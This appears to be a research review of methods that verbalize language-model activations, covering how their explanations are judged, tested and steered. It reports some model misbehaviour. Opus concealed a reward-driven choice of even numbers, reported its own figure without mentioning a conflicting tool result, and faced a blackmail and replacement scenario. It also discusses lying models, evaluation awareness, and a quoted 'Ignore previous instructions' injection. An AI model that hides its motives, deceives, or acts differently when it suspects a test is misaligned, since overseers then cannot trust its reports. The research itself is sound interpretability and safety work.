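In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) systematically studied the choice of positions. They used the released NLAs for four open models to explain every position in their transcripts, producing 4.7 million explanations. The transcripts came from four datasets. Two contain attempts to give a model unauthorized instructions, for example by hiding a command in a film review. The third, Liars' Bench, contains honest and dishonest replies, and the fourth contains transcripts from Taboo models. Another language model, without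 access to the transcript, judged whether each explanation concerned the relevant threat.

They then tried to predict the relevant positions before generating any explanation. They computed 13 signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, its attention to the opening tokens and how far an activation has moved from the one before. They also tried a simple ranker that works without running the model, using a token's position in the transcript and its role in the chat, such as user message or final reply. In 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model, this ranker separated relevant from irrelevant positions better than the best single signal.

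The table compares the success rate of audits that explain only 5% of the positions with that of audits that explain every position. An audit succeeds if it yields at least one relevant explanation, except in the last column, where it must yield three.

| Dataset | Chat structure | Random choice | Chat structure, three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
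| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | – | – |

The perfect scores on Tensor Trust mean little because most explanations there count as relevant, wherever they come from. The system prompt instructs the model to protect an access code, and the judge accepts an explanation that describes the model obeying that instruction. The transcripts are also short, with median lengths ranging from 74 to 264 tokens, so 5% is about 4 to 13 explanations.

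Relevance is also a weaker standard than truth. On OpenPromptInjection, an explanation can count as relevant by quoting "Ignore previous instructions" from the text. On Liars' Bench, about two-thirds of the relevant positions for Llama 3.3 70B are in system messages, and most of the relevant positions come from transcripts whose system prompt tells the model to lie. An explanation that mentions deception at such a position may only be repeating the instruction.

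The Taboo results are more convincing. In parts of the transcript where the text was identical for all three secret words, explanations named the model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Over the whole transcript, they named the right word at 14–27% of positions. A window of 64 positions would contain 9 to 17 of these, so by the arithmetic above, averaging should help slightly. Bazzani and Mossing found the opposite, but they used a different model, and the number of positions where a verbalizer names a word does not show how strong the signal is at each one.

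The ranker would not transfer directly to the night-bus passage, which has no chat roles. It also learned from labeled explanations of similar transcripts, in which the threat tends to occur in the same place. A comparable ranker for newspaper columns might use sentence ends, paragraph ends and distance from the opening. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues suggesting that models store a summary of the preceding text at punctuation marks, which would favor sentence ends. But punctuation marks and the first token also often have a few extremely large activation values. For most of the Taboo and Liars' Bench models, the best single signal ranked one of these tokens highest in every transcript, and its explanation was never relevant.

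Liars' Bench had the lowest score. Torrielli and colleagues suggest this is because whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the system prompt requested, what earlier turns established and what the reply finally says, so the evidence may be spread across several positions. The same is true of an argument that runs through several paragraphs. Someone then has to find several relevant explanations and put them together.

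### Summaries of many explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model can search, group and summarize explanations because they are ordinary text. They recommend reading explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, since these are more often true of the text. This works well for a property that holds throughout a passage. For example, they could count mentions of Russian along a transcript because the user's supposed first language stays the same throughout. Repetition is a poorer guide if the verbalizer tends to produce the same kind of statement whatever the passage, such as a genre label at the start of every explanation.

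A summary of relations is harder to interpret. Suppose an NLA explains the four full stops of the night-bus passage, and the explanations mention a claim that the bus is worth its cost, a concession about empty seats, cleaners who have no other way home, and a recommendation to the council. A language model summarizing them would almost certainly write that the cleaners' situation supports the claim and answers the objection. None of the four explanations states either relation, so the summarizer would have added them, as a person would when reading a list of features.

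If the explanation of the activation at the third full stop already included the claim that the sentence answers the objection about empty seats, researchers could test that claim on that one activation. To check a summary, researchers can therefore delete every statement about how parts of the passage relate from the local explanations and summarize them again. If the new summary still contains the same argument structure, the original summary is not evidence that the model represented that structure.

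Unlike a single explanation, a sequence of explanations can indicate where in the text a piece of information first becomes readable, which can suggest how the model used it. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations at different tokens suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer.

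The researchers arrived at this account of how the model connects two parts of a transcript by reading local explanations in sequence, but they used an attribution graph to establish the connection. The graph, which estimates how strongly SAE features at various positions affect an output, showed that the model attended to both numbers when it answered, but more strongly to its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point and cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model follows. A summary of many such readings can suggest where to look for a connection between two sentences, but confirming it requires a method that measures how one position affects another.

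## Testing whether an explanation is true and comes from the activation

Suppose an NLA is given the activation at the full stop after [2] in the night-bus passage and generates the claim that the writer is conceding an objection. The claim is true of the passage, but the activation may not carry it, because the verbalizer could have recovered the words "True, most of its seats are empty" and recognized the concession itself. Each claim raises three questions: whether it is true of the passage, whether the activation carries it, and whether the text alone could have supplied it. Most published tests address only one of these questions.

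### Checking claims against the passage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations of the Opus 4.6 NLA claim by claim. Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims about the input text, judged whether the text supported each one, and rated how specific it was. For a text on Korean history, the claim that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty is thematic, a mention of someone called Jungjong names an entity, and an alleged quotation is a specific detail. The text supported thematic claims more often than specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject.

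True claims were also more likely to recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

Δ(c) = ‖h − AR(z without c)‖² − ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z the explanation, c the claim and AR the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. For individual transcripts, the differences were too noisy to make Δ a reliable test of a single claim.

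Neither pattern helps much with discourse relations. It only becomes clear at the end of [3] that the sentence answers the objection about empty seats, so a correct claim about this may appear in just one of the last ten explanations. Δ also depends on what else the explanation contains. If the explanation also quotes "True" and "no other way home", the reconstructor may do as well without the sentence that connects them.

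*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. One LLM judge received only the explanation and answered questions about the text, including which of ten candidates was the real continuation. A second judge compared the explanation with the text before the activation and labeled each of its claims as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

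| Model | Classification | Choice of continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation these claims occupy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can be very useful for identifying a text even when most of its claims fail the check. In one example, the text reveals that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly states that the text gives someone's full name, but the names it includes are wrong ("Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell").

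Lek and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the preceding text states or entails it, so the third numerical column is not the share of false claims. A correct prediction about the next sentence would count as unsupported. So would a correct report that the model believes a user is Russian, if the model had inferred this mistakenly.

The two groups also disagree about whether false claims become more common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that it rose. Lek and colleagues also combined the share of failed claims and the number of writing defects into one index, whose correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better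 reconstruction must bring more confabulation.

### Training for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. Opus 4.8 received the text up to the activation, four continuations sampled from the model, and a group of explanations, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The reward became

r = r_rec + β(s − 5)/4

where r_rec is the reconstruction reward. A score of 9 adds β and a score of 1 subtracts it. They set β to 0.0213, which made the new term responsible for about half of the variation in reward.

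Applying such supervision throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vaguer. One text announced an event of Cornell's Korean language program. The baseline NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", in a "likely university setting", and added that the text was now introducing some broader significance. This explanation has fewer errors, but it would fit many other announcements.

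Bazzani and Mossing therefore limited the supervision to the last 50 steps of training. Accuracy improved substantially, and Opus's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The explanations became less sensitive to injected concepts, but results on the other evaluations did not decline meaningfully. Opus 4.8 also measured the accuracy, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge.

The judge can use the four sampled continuations to check claims about discourse, such as "a recommendation comes next", against what the model would write. Claims about relations between sentences are harder to reward. The judge's instructions treat claims about the author's intent as uncheckable, so these claims neither raise nor lower the reward. RST defines its relations by the writer's intentions, so a judge could reasonably ignore a claim that [3] is there to make readers believe [1]. Rewarding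 accuracy also penalizes an explanation that correctly reports a model's misreading, because the judge compares the claim with the text.

Lek and colleagues avoid this last problem by changing how the reward uses the activation. They first show that ordinary reconstruction can leave informative explanations unrewarded. All activations have length 1, and even an ideal reconstructor has an expected error of

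2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of the activations compatible with explanation z. In their example, the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the mean of the remaining two is still zero. The error stays at 2, as it would without any explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation h, x = ah + bε, where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. In an invented example, h is (1, 0), a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and x is (0.5, 0.5). Without the explanation, the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. With the explanation "horizontal", it is about (0.80, 0) and the error falls to 0.04, so the explanation now earns a reward. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial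 gains in usefulness, with a smaller increase in confabulation and fewer writing defects. But the reward still depends only on predicting the activation, so an explanation with false wording can still earn a reward.

### Recovering the text before answering

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. In their method, AVPO (activation verbalization through preference optimization), an inverter reconstructs a text from the activation at its last token, without receiving any question. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can read the reconstruction to check whether the information was already missing.

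The inverter first learns to reproduce texts word by word. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, which receive the score

R = λ_g G + λ_d D + λ_a A

G measures how well the question-answering model answers a question about the gist, and D measures how well it answers one about a detail. A measures how well the proper nouns and numbers match. The weights λ add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues form pairs of better and worse reconstructions, train the inverter to prefer the better one, and repeat this for several rounds.

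They tested this on texts of up to 64 tokens, including news, encyclopedia entries and chat messages. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B and an inverter built on Qwen3-4B, four rounds raised the gist score from 0.346 to 0.625 and the detail score from 0.433 to 0.623. The Universal Activation Verbalizer, the strongest earlier method, scored 0.454 for gist and 0.531 for detail. The share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%. Qwen3-32B answered the questions, judged the answers and supplied the training rewards, so the inverter may partly have learned to produce text that suits that model.

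None of the three rewards measures how sentences relate to each other. A reconstruction of the night-bus passage could get the gist right but present the empty seats as the writer's main point, and the passage has no proper nouns for A to compare. AVPO is still a useful baseline because it is explicitly a text inversion method. If the question-answering model can identify [2] as a concession from the reconstruction, then an NLA's description of [2] as a concession is not evidence that the target model had classified it as one.

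### Hidden codes and independent support

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, for example in the choice of words or the order of paragraphs. The reconstruction would then be accurate for reasons that a reader could not find in the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, then measuring the FVE again. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

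Summarizing the explanation in two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it for coherence, which removed contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the losses unsurprising because both changes remove information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the reconstructor must be getting something from them other than their literal content. In the Jonn Hart example, the three wrong names together might convey an unusual surname with "ell" in it, although no reader would infer that from any one of them.

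The tests also cannot detect a code based on word meanings, such as writing "rebuttal" for every concession, because a paraphrase or a French translation would preserve it.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audits the reconstruction test and finds that models passed it by conveying only the gist or by using private codes. Training aimed at the test led to collapse or to gaming the measure. Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a probe can read chosen content from its activations. In a controlled setting, this raised the share of that content covered by a probe-based auditor from 37% to 100%. This approach is of limited use for finding out what an existing model represents, because it changes the model. At larger scale, however, a probe also ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones. Researchers could check claims about discourse in the same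 way, by training a probe on annotated concessions and applying it wherever an explanation mentions a concession.

SAE features can also support an explanation, independently of the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the explanations and the features active at the same position, but they add that agreement is hard to measure because the claims are often more specific than the features. This problem is serious for claims about discourse. A feature for opinion writing would be consistent with "the writer answers an objection about empty seats" but would not confirm it. We should also compare the features with explanations from other passages, since a feature that broad agrees with many of them.

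### Answers that need only the text

Even a claim that is true and recoverable from the activation may reflect only the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of the success of earlier methods the input alone could explain. It defines privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

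They started with six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered using only the input text and the question, without activations. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as Pan and colleagues' trained decoder, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline scored 0.68, the decoder 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The decoder is a copy of the target model, so it has the same factual knowledge. When it correctly answers "dollar", we can't tell whether it read the currency from the activations or read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

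To show that this second route is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. Llama's accuracy also averaged 0.64 over the six sets, although the decoder did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.59). With only one activation per text, the inversion route matched Patchscopes on about half of the sets.

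Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. In the first version, people had attributes that their names suggest, and the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Li and colleagues then shuffled the attributes and fine-tuned a new target on them. The verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. With invented attributes, it got nothing right.

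In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned facts about invented people and the target had not. The verbalizer's answers still matched what it had learned 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would produce some of these matches. Karvonen and colleagues' later oracles did better on PersonaQA, so broader training helps somewhat.

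The verbalizer's own knowledge includes how to interpret discourse, as well as facts such as what currency Americans use. For example, it can recognize without the activation that "True" before an admission usually introduces a concession. A discourse version of PersonaQA would need a target fine-tuned to interpret passages in an unusual way, such as treating every conceded point as the writer's real opinion, and a verbalizer without that training. Nobody seems to have built one.

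Several tests by Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, come closer to discourse because they concern the state of an argument. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version lacked necessary information. In one pair, the complete version gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its floor area. From Qwen3-32B's answers they took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in an answer to either version. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the complete cases.

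This is strong evidence against the oracle's answers but weaker evidence about the activations. Jakkli and colleagues do not report a probe for this test, so the activations at such fragments may not record that a dimension is missing. They did train a probe for a test of flattery, and it separated flattering from ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle reached 0.60 at best. However, they scored the probe on its own training data, so its advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

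The oracle also had to explain why Qwen was about to backtrack at some 2,300 points in its arithmetic. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, or about 5% after removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. A language model given only the tokens whose activations the oracle received answered none of 181 cases correctly. When it was also given the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly. The oracle therefore used more than those tokens, but many of the answers could be guessed from the problem statement.

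In another 15 cases, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the probed tokens the same. Every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one case, its answer changed from algebraic identities to checking digits, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the probed tokens. The oracle did somewhat better when given four kinds of reasoning shift to choose from, answering 66% correctly compared with 47% for a model reading the same tokens. With 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers.

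Running the oracle without any activations is another easy control. Jakkli and colleagues tried this on topics Qwen avoids for political reasons, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers came from its own knowledge.

### Identical text with different answers

Torrielli and colleagues found that when models with different secret words processed identical text, explanations of their activations named each model's own word far more often than another model's. Text inversion therefore cannot explain the difference. The verbalizers' own knowledge cannot explain it either, because they came from the original models and were not trained on the secret words.

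*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applies the same logic to 20 secret words. Without activations, the oracle's input is identical for every word, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. The paper reports that all four oracles exceeded this level. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6% with activations from the middle.

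These experiments show that verbalizers can report information that isn't in the input, but that information is a single word that fine-tuning made important throughout a conversation. The same design is hard to apply to discourse relations, because a good enough reader can always infer the correct relation between two sentences from the text alone. The informative cases are therefore those where the model represents a relation that departs from the text, or where two models represent the same passage differently and the explanations differ accordingly.

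### Broad claims and passages of the same genre

Claims about discourse are often thematic, and thematic claims are the easiest to get right because there are only a few common genres, most columns contain an objection, and most paragraphs either continue a point or turn to a new one. The warm-start prompt for NLAs includes the example that evidence or a counterargument comes next, which would fit almost any argument. Oracles also tend to give generic answers. In Jakkli and colleagues' tests on reasoning, Opus classified 49.4% of the oracles' answers as vague or generic.

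One control is to check each description against a second passage as well. Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge accepts 90% of descriptions as true of their own passage and 70% as true of another passage in the same genre, such as a different column about local services. If every description accepted for the other column is also accepted for its own, then 70 out of 100 are accepted for both and 20 only for their own. About 78% of the apparent successes (70 out of 90) would also have been accepted for the wrong passage.

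One can also ask how well the verdicts identify the right passage. Someone who picks the accepted passage, and guesses when the judge accepts or rejects both, will be right with probability

½ + (0.90 − 0.70)/2 = 60%

If the comparison passage were a recipe that the judge accepted only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 92.5%. The descriptions would seem highly specific, although they would mostly just identify the passage as opinion writing.

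Even a second column may be too easy a comparison for claims about relations. Lek and colleagues use closer pairs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book cannot answer who lent it. They measure

log [p(y | z_own) / p(y | z_other)]

where y is the correct answer, z_own the explanation for the text itself, z_other the explanation for its near twin, and p the judge's probability. For their retrained NLAs, the average rose from about 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. In terms of the ratio, this is an increase from about 1.8–3 to about 3.3–11.

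This is good evidence that reconstruction training makes explanations more specific to their texts. However, part of each ratio comes from the wrong explanation misleading the judge. For example, if the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without an explanation, 0.8 with the right one and 0.2 with the wrong one, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, but the right explanation contributes only 0.47 of that. The average also covers 12 tasks, from tense and pronouns to topic and sentiment. Only the entailment task, which tests whether one statement follows from another, involves something like a discourse relation.

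A comparable twin of the night-bus passage would also mention the bus, the empty seats and the cleaners, but it would concede that the cleaners need the bus and argue from the empty seats. A description that fits the original but not the twin has captured the direction of the argument. Passing this test would not rule out text inversion, because a verbalizer that recovered the whole passage would pass easily.

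### Errors of the judge

All of these percentages depend on the judge. If t is the true share of correct claims, a the share of correct claims that the judge accepts and b the share of incorrect claims that it accepts, the measured rate is

b + (a − b)t

Suppose the judge in the invented example accepts 95% of correct claims and 40% of incorrect ones. A measured 90% then means about 91% of the descriptions are true of their own passage, and a measured 70% means about 55% are true of the other passage. The real difference is 36 points, although the measured difference is only 20. A judge that is equally lenient with both passages therefore makes descriptions look less specific than they are. Without the control, its leniency would only make them look more accurate.

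Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Haiku 4.5 as generally reliable with occasional mistakes. It may have made one when it judged a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* false because the text did not mention that source. That is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. If the text cited the Annals in English, as the chronicle in the warm-start example does, the verbalizer had named the right work in another language.

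Two of the authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed on 97% of them with the grader that looked for mentions of an evaluation. High agreement can be misleading when most of the correct answers are the same. If nine out of ten explanations had no such mention, a grader that always answered "no" would reach 90%. The authors adjusted the instructions for another grader, which scored auditing reports, until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports, so its agreement on those reports isn't evidence of how well it does on new ones.

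This kind of agreement can also fail to distinguish an explanation from a simpler one. Šekrst and Geld object that tests of evaluation awareness never check whether the state is a belief that the model is being tested, since a state that recorded only that the prompt looks artificial would give the same results. Similarly, the explanation "The model expects an objection" could agree with the tests even if the activation records only that the text is a column.

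Even careful human judges may disagree about discourse relations, and the right label can depend on the annotation rules, as with Contrast and Concession in the PDTB. A judge who reads the explanation first may also accept whatever label it gives. It would be safer to have several annotators label the relation before they read any explanation, and to score the explanations separately on passages where the annotators disagree.

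## Testing explanations by changing the text or the model's state

Many explanations imply predictions about what the model will do next. If the activation at a line break carries a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", then changing that plan should change the line. If the model represents a prompt as a likely test, a more natural prompt should weaken that representation. Such predictions can fail even when an explanation fits the text perfectly, so testing them provides evidence that a judge can't get by comparing the explanation with the passage.

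### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this content affected the next line, they rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the rescaled difference to the real activation:

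Δ = AR(z_edit) − AR(z_orig)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here z_orig and z_edit are the two versions of the explanation, AR is the reconstructor, h is the activation at the line break, and α is the strength of the intervention. The intervention changes the activation only at that token and in the layer that the NLA explains.

Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation h limits the damage from imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the explanation misses a part e of h, so that AR(z_orig) = h − e, and the edit adds d, so that AR(z_edit) = h − e + d. The difference is d, so adding it to h gives h + d, which still contains e.

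At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The paper reports a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the steering changed the word without producing another plan that fit the couplet. Changing "rabbit" to "habit" would be a better test of planning, because the model could follow the edit and still rhyme.

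Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Haiku result is stronger evidence than the steering because everything the model received at that token and layer came from the written explanation. For Opus, the researchers suggest that the plan may matter most in another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in reconstruction.

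These experiments test the reconstructor at least as much as the verbalizer. If someone changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of an unrelated text about pets, the reconstructor might return much the same direction. If that direction redirected the couplet equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a usable vector, but not that the original explanation correctly described the model's plan.

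### From reward to penalty

In the couplet experiment, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the steering may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this objection with a different task. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

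The researchers edited explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, replacing statements that even numbers are rewarded with statements that they are penalized. They averaged the resulting direction over five explanations, added it at that token only, and repeated this ten times. Odd answers were more common than when they added a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

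There is no reason why a vector that only promoted the word "penalty" would make the model produce odd numbers. The edit didn't add the word "odd" or any particular number, so the model had to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt. The result is therefore better evidence that the explanation describes something the model uses to choose its answer.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model came to believe in a penalty, since the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

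The vector may also have simply erased the reward. Because the user had asked for an odd number, this would have the same effect as introducing a penalty. A random vector doesn't control for this, because it has no particular tendency to erase the reward. One could instead ask the model for any number between 0 and 100. A penalty on even numbers should then push the answers toward odd ones, while erasing the reward should only return them to the model's usual mix.

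Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the behavior depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and the sampling settings, and that it does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Suspicion of a test

Researchers can also leave the explanations unedited and change the model's situation. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 reads that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model does not blackmail him or mention a test, but an explanation includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether the model had this suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the explanations changed to match.

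They counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 explanations from random positions referred to an evaluation. The grader had to distinguish these references from mere descriptions of a task's format. "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a programming benchmark, counted as awareness, but a phrase about an Indian chemistry exam did not.

The simplest comparison was between evaluations and real use. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never openly mentioned a test. The researchers treat the two flagged transcripts as a rough noise level. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ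 from ordinary use.

They next steered the model by subtracting activations for a control prompt from activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then adding or subtracting this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even on benchmarks where the model never openly mentioned a test. But steering puts the idea of a test into the activations that the verbalizer then describes, so the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect that idea.

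Similar directions can also affect what models write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering toward awareness made several open models mention evaluations more often, though by widely varying amounts. A judge's score for such mentions rose by up to about 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, but only 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

For the last experiment, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a compound's spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. This is the most natural of the three changes, but it is also the easiest to explain by text inversion, because a verbalizer that recovered the wording would mention exams less often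 once the prompts no longer looked like exam questions. A useful baseline would be a language model that guesses from the text alone whether each prompt is a test.

### Direction without calibration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that a score of 20% does not mean that in 20% of cases the model believes it is being evaluated. One reason is that the score depends on how many positions they sample. If 1% of the positions would produce a mention of a test, sampling 50 positions would flag about 40% of the transcripts, sampling 10 would flag about 10%, and sampling 200 would flag about 87%, even though the model's state is the same.

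The direction of a change in the score is more robust than the score's absolute value. If a more realistic prompt lowers the share of relevant positions in each transcript, the expected score falls whether the researchers sample 10 positions or 200. The three experiments can therefore support the claim that the score rises and falls with the model's suspicion, even though its absolute value is arbitrary.

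Comparisons between different evaluations are less reliable because the ranking can depend on how many positions are sampled. In an invented example, a fifth of the transcripts in evaluation A mention a test at half of their positions and the rest never do, while every transcript in evaluation B mentions one at 1% of its positions. Sampling 50 positions per transcript finds at least one mention in 20% of A's transcripts and about 40% of B's. Sampling 10 positions still finds one in 20% of A's transcripts, but in only about 10% of B's.

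The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, it indicated less suspicion than the model openly expressed in its writing, so an unflagged transcript is weak evidence that the model had no suspicion.

### Whether a hint caused an answer

A model that gives a wrong answer after a misleading hint may have followed the hint or may have made the same mistake without it. To test whether explanations can tell these cases apart, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions in one prompt. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and an incorrect option in the last. They also asked the last question without the hint. The hint had influenced the answer if Qwen chose the marked option with the hint but answered correctly without it, and had not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer both times. They asked each version five times and kept only items where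 at least four of the five answers agreed.

This left 438 items of each kind, matched on difficulty. Opus 4.8 read an explanation of the activation at the final square, together with 48 labeled explanations from other items, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. The correct label depends on what Qwen would have done without the hint, so recovering the prompt does not reveal the label. In a similar test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the label depends only on whether the squares mark correct answers, which anyone can check in the text.

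Longer training and wider inputs brought no improvement on this hint test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. The choice of position could also matter. Unless the marked option comes last, Qwen has not yet read all the options when it reaches the square, and it may settle on an answer only later. Testing at the final token before the answer could help separate these explanations.

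### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, extended this kind of test to behavior that nobody had planted. They start from the premise that a good explanation of a model's behavior should help someone predict how the behavior changes when the prompt changes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It stated that the function returns values from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. The parameter names had apparently misled it, since it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after they were changed to "a" and "b" and the rest of the code was left the same.

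The researchers found such cases by having Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behavior in a model's responses to real users' prompts, edit the prompts, and measure how often the behavior still occurred. They turned the results into claims that an edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15, and left out the cases in between.

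A language model then estimated the probability of each claim, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to an interpretability tool. With an NLA, it could choose up to 32 positions per call. The tools could only read activations, because a tool that changed them would come close to running the experiment itself. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE features |
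|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

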